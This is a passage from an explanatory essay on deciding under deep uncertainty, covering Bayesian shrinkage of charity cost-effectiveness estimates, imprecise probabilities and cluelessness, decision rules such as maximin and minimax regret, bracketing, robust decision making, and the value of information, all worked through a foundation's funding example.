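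For the foundation's programme, the same formula leaves 92% of the estimate after a lead time of 5 years and 71% after 25 years. A 25-year lead time would therefore shrink the estimate much less than the noise already in the model does. But the yearly growth in error is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. In the study's most pessimistic linear case, which doesn't control for differences in question difficulty, the error grows by 0.0058 a year. That would leave only 27% of the estimate after 25 years and 10% after 84. The estimate would fall to 10% after 68 years if the error's growth accelerates, and after 13,276 years if it slows down.

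The 25-year figures deserve somewhat more trust than the 561-year one, which extrapolates from at most 20 years of data.

The model also holds the variance of the prior constant. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people may be less sure in advance about distant effects than near ones. If the prior's variance grew as fast as the error, distance would cause no extra shrinkage. The trials may also make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because researchers are more likely to follow up programmes that they expect to have lasting effects.

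### Where the prior comes from

A website that ranks beers can get its prior from its own records. GiveWell's essay describes how BeerAdvocate treats each beer as if it already had 10 reviews at the average score of 3.66 out of 5. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a score of 3.97, and a hundred give it 4.88. The site still had to choose the number 10. Karnofsky believes that it once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones in the rankings when the site lowered it.

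Charities don't have such a list. A donor judging a deworming charity could compare it with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and Karnofsky notes that nobody has the average for any of these groups. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, shows how much this choice matters. He takes a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumes that it describes a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, a typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, saving a life through a typical charity costs about $4,500. A wider prior makes the typical charity look worse in Barry's calculation because he fixes the top of the range, whereas the foundation fixes the middle.

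The prior's centre also matters, and it needs to be explicit because it is easy to choose one by accident. Thrasymachus corrects an estimate that malaria nets provide a year of healthy life for $45. He converts this to 2,222 healthy years per $100,000, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by 0.9 to account for the quality of the estimate, and converts back to get $97. With 0.8 instead of 0.9, the answer is $210. Multiplying the logarithm by 0.9 shrinks it towards zero, which amounts to a prior centred on one healthy year per $100,000, so the answer depends on the choice of units. The same method would have given $61 if he had counted healthy years per $1,000, and $122 if he had counted them per $1 million.

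Thrasymachus suggests getting better evidence by comparing independent estimates of the same projects, or by checking how far an evaluator's past estimates fell when more data came in. The foundation would learn little about the prior's spread from unchecked estimates. Their variance is the prior's variance plus the error's, so it would be about 13.2 with a prior spread of 1 and 16.2 with a prior spread of 2. Even if the foundation knew the size of the error exactly, it would need roughly 200 estimates to tell these apart. A couple of dozen finished programmes with well-measured benefits would be better evidence of the prior's spread.

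### Fat-tailed priors

The priors so far have been normal or lognormal. A prior with fatter tails makes very large true values more likely, so a very large estimate needs less correction. Suppose an estimate of 10 has a standard error of 1. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shrinks it to 5. A standard Cauchy prior, whose tails follow a power law, shrinks it only to about 9.8.

Some evidence for such priors comes from medicine. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* describes a prior fitted to more than 20,000 effects in the Cochrane database of medical evidence, with each effect measured against its standard error. A Cauchy distribution fits them very well, so small effects need a lot of shrinkage and very large ones need little. Another commenter says that, in general, a very high measurement is mostly error if the errors have the fatter tail, and mostly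 real if the true values do.

The foundation's decision can depend on the tails of the prior even when two priors look alike in the middle. The lognormal prior with a spread of 1 puts half of all programmes between $2.5 million and $9.8 million. A prior in which the logarithm of the benefit follows a Cauchy distribution can have the same median and the same middle half, but one programme in twenty then returns more than about $350 million, compared with $26 million under the lognormal. Combining this Cauchy prior with the model's estimate gives an expected benefit of about $240 million, compared with $9.1 million using the lognormal. Without the model's estimate, the expected benefit under the Cauchy prior would be infinite.

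Ord raised a version of this objection in 2011. He accepts that people should correct their estimates, but thinks a lognormal is the wrong prior for Pascal's mugger. A lognormal doesn't quite fit health programmes either, because some do harm, and others save so much money that their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky replied that lognormal priors are more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord allows, and that most of his own argument doesn't depend on them. Karnofsky is right that a rough estimate needs some correction under any sensible prior. His stronger claim, that a rough enough estimate should count for almost nothing, depends on how thin the prior's tail is.

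### Whether a prior can represent ignorance

A more basic objection is that people often have no prior to use. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) was written by someone who had spent about two and a half years as a research analyst at GiveWell, mostly leading work on its main cost-effectiveness models. It accepts that Smith and Winkler's remedy may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on its past estimates and their results. Most donors don't have that data, and many of the causes they consider are new.

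He borrows the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a simple solution that requires something people don't have. His example is a made-up prior for whether a technology will arrive in his lifetime. He describes choosing 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, before settling on 1 in 1,000. Putting that number into a formula makes it look as well founded as the odds of a coin toss. He argues that assuming all possibilities are equally likely doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

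One reply, from Nate Soares, is that people have to act anyway, so they need some probability to act on. Coverage Critic quotes this argument and rejects it because people can choose without using probabilities. Karnofsky instead replies that people always know something about what their actions usually achieve, so claiming to have no prior ignores evidence. But he also thinks that writing the prior down can make it less accurate, because intuition draws on more experience than anyone can list. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, agrees that the formula is more useful for showing that a literal estimate is misleading than for producing a precise replacement.

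Coverage Critic finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, and anyone who can't is just using good judgement. He doesn't offer a formula of his own, but recommends that donors assess an opportunity using several models and favour projects whose results they can observe.

The foundation's case supports both sides. The formula cannot supply the prior spread, and a foundation that picked 1 or 2 because it was a round number would be hiding its ignorance in the way Coverage Critic describes. But the calculation does replace a vague argument about a $14 billion estimate with a narrower question about how often programmes return more than about $30 million. If the prior is lognormal with a median of $5 million, one programme in twenty does so at the tipping point of 1.08. A foundation that accepts that shape and median should fund the programme only if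 it thinks such successes are more common. Records of past programmes might answer that question. If they don't, the foundation is left with several reasonable priors, only some of which favour funding the programme.

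## Choosing when no single average can be defended

If the foundation's prior has a spread of 1, funding the programme loses $0.9 million on average. With a spread of 2, it gains $25.6 million. Suppose the foundation's staff have checked every record they can get and have no good reason to prefer any spread from 1 to 2 over the others. They could pick one, or give each spread a weight and average over them. Some philosophers and economists think the staff should instead keep the whole range, as a set of probability functions, one for each spread. The staff then need a rule for choosing when the best option depends on which function they use.

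### Why the evidence might support only a set

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against such sets but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics about bags like this, and there is no symmetry like that of a coin. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. More intelligence or computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. It seems natural to say that the probability covers a range, such as 10% to 80%.

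*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explores the view that when the evidence supports several probability functions equally, a rational person stays neutral between them by including them all. Greaves does not fully endorse this view.

Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, objects to single probabilities on more practical grounds. Analysts get more attention for definite recommendations, so they adopt assumptions they can't defend and work out the best policy for a world in which those assumptions hold. A government that believes the analysis may choose badly, and it will see no reason to pay for research that could correct the mistake.

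### Four rules for choosing with a set

Let $EU_P(A)$ be the expected utility of option *A* according to a probability function *P* in the set. Four rules are common:

- **Maximality.** An option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected utility under every *P*.
- **E-admissibility.** An option is permissible if at least one *P* gives it the highest expected utility, or ties it for the highest.
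- **Maximin.** Choose the option whose lowest expected utility, $\min_P EU_P(A)$, is highest.
- **Minimax regret.** The regret of *A* under *P* is $\max_B EU_P(B) - EU_P(A)$, which is how far *A* falls short of the best option if *P* is right. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

For the foundation, the numbers in millions of dollars are:

| Option | Net benefit, prior spread 1 | Net benefit, prior spread 2 | Lowest | Largest regret |
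|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme | −0.9 | +25.6 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |

Under maximin, the foundation keeps its money, because funding could lose $0.9 million on average. Under minimax regret, it funds the programme, because wrongly refusing could cost far more than wrongly funding. Under maximality and E-admissibility, it may do either, because funding is better than keeping the money at spreads above 1.08 and worse below that.

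Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a partner offers to take half the programme. The foundation would pay half the cost and count half the benefit, but it would also pay $0.2 million in legal fees. The half share would be worth between −$0.65 million and $12.6 million. If the programme is worth more than its cost, funding all of it beats the half share, and if it isn't, keeping the money does. No prior makes the half share best, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it, because neither alternative beats it under every prior. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) counts this as the main fault of maximality, but he thinks the alternatives also have faults and that maximality may still be preferable overall.

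A more obvious fault of maximin is that it ignores everything except the bottom of the range. Under maximin, the foundation would refuse to risk an average loss of $0.9 million even if the top of the range were $25 billion. In public policy, spending on vague threats can also take money away from known ones. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, told 812 American adults that tests in four states had found high concentrations of the weedkiller atrazine in drinking water, and asked what they would pay each year to remove it from their own. Those who thought it endangered them would pay $229 on average, and those who weren't sure would pay $168. The overall average of $147 would be justified only if atrazine killed about 4,800 Americans a year, almost as many as die from injuries at work. Viscusi and his co-authors think the real risk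 is far smaller, and warn that "better safe than sorry" can be bad advice.

Minimax regret takes the top of the range into account, but it can depend on it too much. When the only alternative is to keep the money, the rule is to pay no more than the midpoint between the lowest and highest expected benefits. Here those are $9.1 million and $35.6 million, so the foundation would pay up to about $22.4 million. Adding a prior spread of 3, which nobody particularly believes in and which gives an expected benefit of $146 million, would more than triple that limit, to about $78 million.

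Adding an option can also change which of the existing options is best under this rule, even if the new one isn't chosen. Suppose a second project would gain $30 million at a prior spread of 1 and lose $10 million at a spread of 2, with its value falling steadily in between. The largest regret is then $30.9 million for funding the original programme, $30 million for keeping the money and $35.6 million for funding the new project. Under this rule, the foundation should therefore keep its money, although it would have funded the original programme if the new project hadn't been available.

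### When the set is too wide to rule anything out

A set that covers only prior spreads from 1 to 2 leaves out much of what a research programme might do. A new treatment could change how many children people have or how much their governments spend on hospitals, and these effects might be larger than the benefit in the foundation's model. The set gets wider as the foundation tries to include them.

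Greaves divides these worries into two kinds. *Simple cluelessness* applies to almost everything anyone does. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and those children's lives affect every later generation. These effects don't fade with time and are unlikely to cancel out in practice, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely ends with exactly as many heads as tails. So nobody can know whether helping her will turn out for the best. But refusing to help seems just as likely to lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century as helping does. The unforeseeable effects of the two choices are therefore equal in expectation, and the visible benefit to the old lady gives helping the higher expected value.

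*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when people have reasons to think one option's distant effects would be systematically better, reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving people bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, but people disagree about whether it raises or lowers it, and about whether a larger population would be good. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, so giving them equal weight has no obvious justification.

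Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets and saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a memorable experience. If the set of reasonable probability functions is wide enough, Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on some of them because of distant effects. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good then doesn't have to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

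In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) put made-up numbers on this case. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for wishes, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for bednets. Wishes then have an expected value of 6, and bednets have an expected value between −60 and 15. Bednets would win under every function if the range stopped just short of 36%, so a small amount of doubt about the future is enough to outweigh a tenfold advantage in the present. Maximin and minimax regret also favour wishes here, but only because the example includes a way for bednets to harm the future and no way for wishes to do so.

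This kind of indecision differs from a tie, which a small bonus for either option would settle. If the foundation's programme became $0.5 million cheaper, its net benefit would range from −$0.4 million to $26.1 million, and maximality would still permit either option. Greaves thinks maximality fails to explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable, since a person who is permitted to do either can just pick one. She prefers a version in which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. That version describes the discomfort better, but it still leaves the foundation to decide.

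She also questions how serious the problem is. People choose careers, have children and vote on taxes with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and few regard this as a crisis. Perhaps donors who feel paralysed are making too much of an ordinary difficulty, or perhaps a set of probabilities is the wrong way to represent their uncertainty. The alternative is for each person to choose by expected value, using their best single probability function. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) notes that Greaves calls this the sceptical response and Mogensen calls it naive.

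### Setting aside what nobody can judge

In the charity case, most people would instinctively buy the bednets and ignore the speculation about population. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this instinct into a rule called *bracketing*. The simplest version, *bottom-up bracketing*, considers each person affected and leaves out anyone for whom the probability functions disagree about which option is better. In the charity example, this leaves out future people, so bednets win by 10 to 1.

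This version can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose option *a* gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat. Option *b* gives Ann nothing but gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would have got nothing under *a*. Nobody has any idea which of them would benefit from which option. The rule therefore leaves out both Bob and Cat, and *a* wins because it is better for Ann, even though *a* always produces a total of 11 and *b* always produces 20.

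Kollin and colleagues prefer *top-down bracketing*, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. In this example, the largest such group is all three people, so *b* wins. In the charity example, it is the two children, so the bednets still win.

Even top-down bracketing can rank options in a circle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, because each comparison may leave out different people. Someone who looks ahead and follows these rankings step by step can end up swapping *a* for a slightly worse version of *a*. To prevent this, the paper first rules out any plan that requires a choice that is worse under the whole set, then applies bracketing only to the remaining plans. This stops the losing trades, but the paper acknowledges that its rule may fail to recommend gathering information even when that seems clearly right, a serious drawback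 for anyone deciding about research.

Bracketing also depends on how people divide up the effects. The paper suggests dividing them by person or by region of space and time, but a different division could leave out different effects. Bracketing also doesn't help with the foundation's original choice. Funding the programme is clearly better for the people who would use its results and clearly worse for whoever would otherwise benefit from the $10 million. The comparison is unclear only when the foundation considers the two groups together. Top-down bracketing then gives no answer, because the verdicts for the two groups conflict.

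Bracketing is most useful when the unclear effects fall on different people from the clear ones, as they do in the charity case. Kollin and colleagues argue that it favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future. They reject a claim by Greaves and William MacAskill that no reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for the far future. For example, Greaves and MacAskill argue that no reasonable probability function would put the benefit of reducing risks from AI as low as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that such efforts could backfire unpredictably, much as research on new pathogens could prevent a pandemic or help someone make a weapon.

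They also argue that people should have wide sets because of *unawareness*, meaning that nobody has thought of all the possibilities. An analyst can add a catch-all for the missing possibilities, but there is no principled way to decide how likely it is or how good or bad its contents would be. *Should you go with your best guess?* likewise argues that rationality doesn't require people to have definite probabilities in such cases, and that we may therefore be clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes its title and position from Elga, dismisses the unawareness argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. That dismissal therefore depends on Elga's case against them.

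### Elga's two bets

Elga considers a person who cares only about money and whose probability for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers this person two bets, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming and won't learn anything about the weather between the two. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both would be foolish. Someone with a single probability for rain never refuses both, because bet A is favourable when that probability is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%.

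With the range from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B is worth between −$7.50 and $10. A person who considers each bet on its own may refuse both under maximality or E-admissibility, and must refuse both under maximin. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that his version of E-admissibility can allow this, because he saw no obligation to use the same probability function for both choices. Elga finds that implausible and concludes that perfectly rational people have a single probability for every claim.

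Minimax regret passes Elga's test. The person would accept both bets, because in each case refusing could cost more than accepting. But Elga has another objection, which he raises against the midpoint rule. Under that rule, a person who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% bets as if it were 45%, and so would pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. It is odd that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price. The objection also applies to minimax regret, which gives the same $45 here and gave the foundation an exact maximum price.

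Another response is to choose a plan for both bets at the start. The person rules out refusing both, because that is worse than taking both under every probability function. Someone who has already refused bet A must then accept bet B, even though bet B would have been optional on its own. Elga objects that refusing bet A doesn't change what bet B pays, so the refusal shouldn't matter to a person who cares only about money.

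Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) reply that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make a series of choices, and that people with sets of probabilities can choose reasonably. Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) also thinks Elga hasn't established his case. Sud (*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, 2013) gives a rule that avoids refusing both bets, but constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for people with sets of probabilities to handle.

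Planning seems a good enough answer in practice. The foundation already has to consider its grants together, and it isn't strange for last month's refusal to affect what it should accept today. But the plan has to cover all of the related choices, and the foundation rarely knows every offer in advance. If it turns down one project because large successes may be rare, and later turns down another because they may be common, it could miss a gain that funding both would have guaranteed.

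The foundation has a simpler argument for using weights. Suppose it considers only prior spreads of 1 and 2. Funding the programme has a positive expected value if the foundation gives the spread of 2 a weight of just 4%. To treat funding and refusing as equally permissible, it has to deny that it can judge whether the spread of 2 deserves even that much weight. The argument helps less in the charity example, because reasonable people could easily disagree about the weight that decides it. Bednets are better if the 80% chance of running out of resources gets a weight below 12%, and wishes are better if it gets more.

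### Plans that hold up in many futures

Engineers and planners face similar problems when they have to build something and can't agree on a forecast. In the late 1980s, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, began working with the US military on using computers to make better decisions under great uncertainty. It became clear that more computing power would not make the future predictable. The researchers therefore turned to looking for plans that would do acceptably well across many possible futures. One result was *robust decision making*, which usually works as follows:

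1. The planners choose a plan to test and say what would count as failure.
2. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, with different assumptions in each.
3. They look for the combination of conditions that best explains the failures.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding steps to take if certain warning signs appear, and test it again.

In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west* (2010), Robert Lempert and David Groves applied this method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for part of southern California. They found that the agency's existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt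 the plan over time eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Another plan eliminated more than 80%. Under it, the agency would store more water underground and expand recycling sooner, but invest in efficiency and storm water capture only if it saw shortages coming.

These percentages are shares of simulated futures, so they don't show how likely the agency is to avoid high costs. The same problem arises in the foundation's example. The programme fails to cover its cost in about 8% of tests if the foundation spaces the prior spreads evenly from 1 to 2, but in about 6% if it spaces their squares evenly over the same range. Neither figure is the probability that the programme is a bad investment, and anyone who treats it as one has unknowingly given every tested spread equal weight.

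Robust decision making also accepts a lower average result in return for fewer bad ones. A plan that does acceptably in every simulation may do much worse on average than a plan that fails in a few and does very well in the rest. Whether a plan passes also depends on what the planners count as failure. The foundation's programme fails if it has to cover its cost on average under every prior in the set, but passes if the foundation can tolerate an average loss of $1 million.

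## What information is worth and when to wait for it

A foundation that cannot settle on a prior needs to know what additional evidence is worth before paying or waiting for it.

The *value of information* is how much more a person expects to gain by choosing after learning something than by choosing before. In the earlier example, a coin toss picks an urn with either 20 or 80 black balls. Drawing is worth 50 on average and the alternative is 40 for certain, so the bettor draws. If the bettor is told in advance which urn it is, they can draw from the urn with 80 black balls, for an expected 80, and take the 40 if it is the other urn. That averages 60, which is 10 more than without the information, so the information is worth 10.

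A single trial draw is worth less, because it is only a clue. A black ball raises the value of drawing to 68, and a white ball lowers it to 32, in which case the bettor takes the 40 instead. The average of 68 and 40 is 54, compared with 50 without the trial draw, so the trial draw is worth 4.

The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning everything that matters to the choice. If θ stands for all the unknown facts and *U*(*a*, θ) is the utility of option *a*, then

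$$\text{EVPI} = E\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a,\theta)\right].$$

In the first term the person learns θ before choosing, and in the second they choose without knowing it. For the urn, perfect information means knowing the colour of the next ball. Half the time the bettor would win 100, and otherwise they would take the 40, so the average is 70 and the EVPI is 20.

A real study produces some data *y* that bear on θ without settling it. Its value is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI):

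$$\text{EVSI} = E_y\left[\max_a E\left[U(a,\theta)\mid y\right]\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a,\theta)\right].$$

A study is worth doing if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is higher than its cost. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017, *Value of Information*), so we can reject a study that costs more than the EVPI without estimating its EVSI.

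The information is valuable only because it might change the bettor's choice. Suppose the certain payment is 10 instead of 40. Drawing is then better than taking the payment whichever urn it is, so learning which urn it is has no value, even though the expected utility of drawing still ranges from 20 to 80. If the certain payment is 30, the trial draw has no value either. It would move the bettor's estimate from 50 to 68 or 32, but the bettor would draw in both cases because both estimates are above 30.

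### Information about the foundation's programme

Suppose the foundation could learn the programme's true benefit instantly and for free. With a prior spread of 1, it would not fund the programme without this information. There is a 28% chance that the true benefit exceeds the $10 million cost, and funding the programme in those cases gains $11 million on average, so perfect information is worth about $3.1 million. With a prior spread of 2, the foundation would fund the programme without the information. Knowing the true benefit would let it avoid an average loss of about $6.5 million in the 55% of cases where the benefit is below the cost, so the information is worth about $3.6 million.

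| Prior spread | Expected benefit | Best choice without the information | Chance that the information changes it | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.9m | Keep the money | 9% | $0.3m |
| 1 | $9.1m | Keep the money | 28% | $3.1m |
| 2 | $35.6m | Fund | 55% | $3.6m |
| 3 | $146m | Fund | 48% | $3.3m |
| No prior (model taken literally) | $14bn | Fund | 37% | $2.8m |

The last row has by far the widest interval, but perfect information is worth less there than with a prior spread of 1. Someone who already plans to fund the programme can only use the information to avoid a bad investment, which saves at most its $10 million cost. Information is worth most, about $3.9 million, at the tipping point of 1.08, where funding the programme and keeping the money are equally good on average.

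A wider interval makes information more valuable if the average stays the same. With a prior spread of 2, a spread of 1.7 remains after using the model. If that doubled to 3.5 while the expected benefit stayed at $35.6 million, perfect information would be worth $8.6 million, because the programme would be much more likely to fail. In the table, however, the average rises along with the width, which makes the foundation more confident about funding the programme.

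A real study would only estimate the benefit. Suppose a pilot project does so with an error spread of 1, which means the top of the 90% interval is 27 times the bottom. The pilot is worth about $2.1 million with the narrow prior and $2.7 million with the wide one. A second model as noisy as the first is worth only $0.6 million with the narrow prior and $0.3 million with the wide one. The foundation should therefore be willing to pay much more for a pilot than for another round of modelling, as long as the result arrives quickly.

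### Asteroids, comets and herring

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies these ideas to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), the risks of events that could severely harm or destroy civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, so he compares measures by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar, which avoids putting a price on a catastrophe.

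Suppose the best measure before research costs $10 billion, and research finds another measure that costs the same but reduces the risk twice as much. Society could spend up to $10 billion on the research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before. Barrett treats this maximum research budget as the value of the information and averages it over 10,000 simulated cases.

His example has two measures:

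- **Tracking and deflecting asteroids** costs $7.5 billion over 30 years. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from bright asteroids that astronomers haven't yet found, but does nothing about dark comets, which telescopes may not see until they are already heading for Earth.
- **Stockpiling a year of food for everyone** costs $1.8 trillion, at $0.70 per person per day. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

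The risks are very uncertain too. Barrett assumes that bright objects at least a kilometre across hit Earth about once every 300,000 years, and that surveys have found 85% of them, none of which will hit soon. Dark comets could be anything from harmless to hitting four times as often as all the bright objects together. For nuclear war, he uses a yearly probability between 0 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as the most likely value.

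If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, tracking asteroids reduces risk about 20 times as much per dollar as storing food, and is better in 99.9% of simulations. If it includes nuclear war, storing food is about two and a half times as good as tracking asteroids on average, and is better in 80% of simulations. Perfect information is worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

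The $2 billion figure makes sense because there is a one in five chance that the research would change the choice. The $400 million is harder to interpret when tracking is almost certain to be better. Barrett notes that his formula can give research a positive value even if the best measure is expected to stay the same, whereas the ordinary EVPI would be zero. He calls the example a simplified illustration, and it leaves out budget limits and the timing of the research.

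Information can also be worth a lot of money without improving the outcome much. Mäntyniemi and colleagues (2009) studied two theories about North Sea herring. In one, the number of young fish levels off as the number of parents grows, and in the other it peaks and then falls. *Optimal design of observational studies* (Karvanen, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the fishing industry should pay up to 240 million Norwegian kroner to find out which theory is right, but that knowing would raise expected utility by only 1.6%. The gain is small because the industry could already choose a level of fishing that did fairly well under both theories.

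The herring study also calculated a "price of overconfidence", which is the expected loss from picking one theory and fishing as if it were certainly true. This differs from the value of information because people can avoid the loss without any research, by taking both theories into account.

### Why free evidence can look harmful

For someone with a single probability function, free evidence never lowers expected utility. I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let *a*\* be the best option before seeing the evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the person can still choose *a*\*, so the best option afterwards is at least as good:

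$$\sum_y P(y)\max_a E[U(a)\mid y] \;\ge\; \sum_y P(y)\,E[U(a^*)\mid y] \;=\; E[U(a^*)].$$

The proof assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule and that looking at the evidence doesn't affect the outcomes.

The result can fail with a set of probabilities. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 15 for heads and loses 10 for tails, so it is worth 2.5 on average. A friend tosses the coin and also draws a ball from the stranger's urn, which holds between 20 and 80 black balls. The friend then offers to say whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches black and tails matches white.

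If the friend reports a match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the ball is black, which is anywhere from 20% to 80%. If the friend reports no match, it becomes the probability that the ball is white, which has the same range. Either report turns an exact 50% into a range from 20% to 80%, which is called *dilation*. The bet is now worth between −5 and 10, so a person who follows maximin refuses it. They know in advance that either report will make them refuse, so they should be willing to pay up to 2.5 not to hear it.

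Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed that people who use sets of probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern used dilation to argue that such people are sometimes better off ignoring even information relevant to what they are trying to predict.

In the coin example, the person refuses the bet after a match because the urn might have only 20 black balls, and after a mismatch because it might have 80. This reasoning is wrong because no single urn justifies both refusals. If they had decided at the start to take the bet whatever they heard, the plan would have been worth 2.5 with every possible urn.

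Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, agree that Good's theorem doesn't extend to sets of probabilities under the plausible decision rules. They think whether free evidence can be bad depends on how people should make a series of choices, and they prefer rules that merely permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to. Maximality only permits it here, because the person may take or refuse the bet after hearing the report. Hearing the report does no harm if they then take the bet.

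Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that under maximin, information never has negative value if the person can commit to a plan that ignores it. He thinks this condition holds when analysts decide which research to fund, because nobody forces them to act on inconclusive results. That seems right for a foundation, which can write down in advance what it will do after each result. It is less convincing for someone who has to choose again after seeing the evidence and can't make themselves stick to the plan.

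Iskandar also distinguishes the range of ordinary EVPIs across the set of probability functions from what the information is worth to someone who follows a particular rule, such as maximin. Analysts could easily confuse the two. In his main example, a health service chooses between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. He combines different readings of the evidence into 12 probability functions and includes every mixture of them. Perfect information is worth £329 per patient under his reference function and between £84 and £514 across the whole set, where the preferred treatment also changes. Under maximin, it is worth about £189.

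If the service considers research worthwhile only when the information is worth at least £250 per patient, the research is worthwhile under the reference function but not under some of the others. At a threshold of £50, it is worthwhile under all of them. The information is worth most under a mixture that makes the two treatments equally good, much as the foundation's information was worth most at the tipping point.

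The value of information under maximin can even lie outside the range of its values under single probabilities. Suppose one option gains 1 in the first of two states and loses 1 in the second, the other option does the reverse, and nobody knows anything about which state is likelier. Perfect information is worth at most 1 under any single probability, but it is worth 2 under maximin because it raises the guaranteed result from −1 to 1. If the person can toss a coin to choose between the options, they can already guarantee an average of 0, so the information is worth 1.

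For the foundation, perfect information is worth between $3.1 million and about $4 million if the prior spread is anywhere from 1 to 2, or any mixture of spreads in that range. The pilot is worth at least $2.1 million in all these cases, so the staff can disagree about whether to fund the programme and still agree to pay $1.5 million for the pilot.

### Waiting for news

Sometimes evidence arrives without anyone paying for a study, as when prices change, other laboratories publish their results, or old programmes finish. Waiting for this evidence can be free, but it still delays action.

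*Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) studies people who make a new choice in every period and whose payoffs from each period add up. It finds that earlier information is better and, less obviously, that people who care more about the near future should prefer an uncertain arrival date to a certain one with the same average. At a discount rate of 5% a year, information that is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15 is worth about 3% more than the same information in year 10. The gain from getting it five years early is larger than the loss from getting it five years late, because the earlier years count for more.

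In their model, a choice made now never limits the choices available later. But someone who builds a dam can't undo that decision the next year. *The option value of waiting* is what a person gains by keeping such an irreversible choice open until they know more.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, ask when to develop a piece of wild land if development cannot be undone. Suppose development is worth 2 more than preservation in the first period. In the second period it is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less, and people will learn which before that period starts. Developing now is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because people can develop the land if the news is good and leave it alone otherwise. They should therefore wait, even though development is better than preservation in the first period and equally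 good on average in the second.

This argument doesn't require risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher call the extra value of preservation *quasi-option value*. In the example it is the full 5, because without the news, keeping the land undeveloped would add no value in the second period. Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

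### A factory that can wait a year

Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) has a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $1,600, which it can't get back. The factory makes one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

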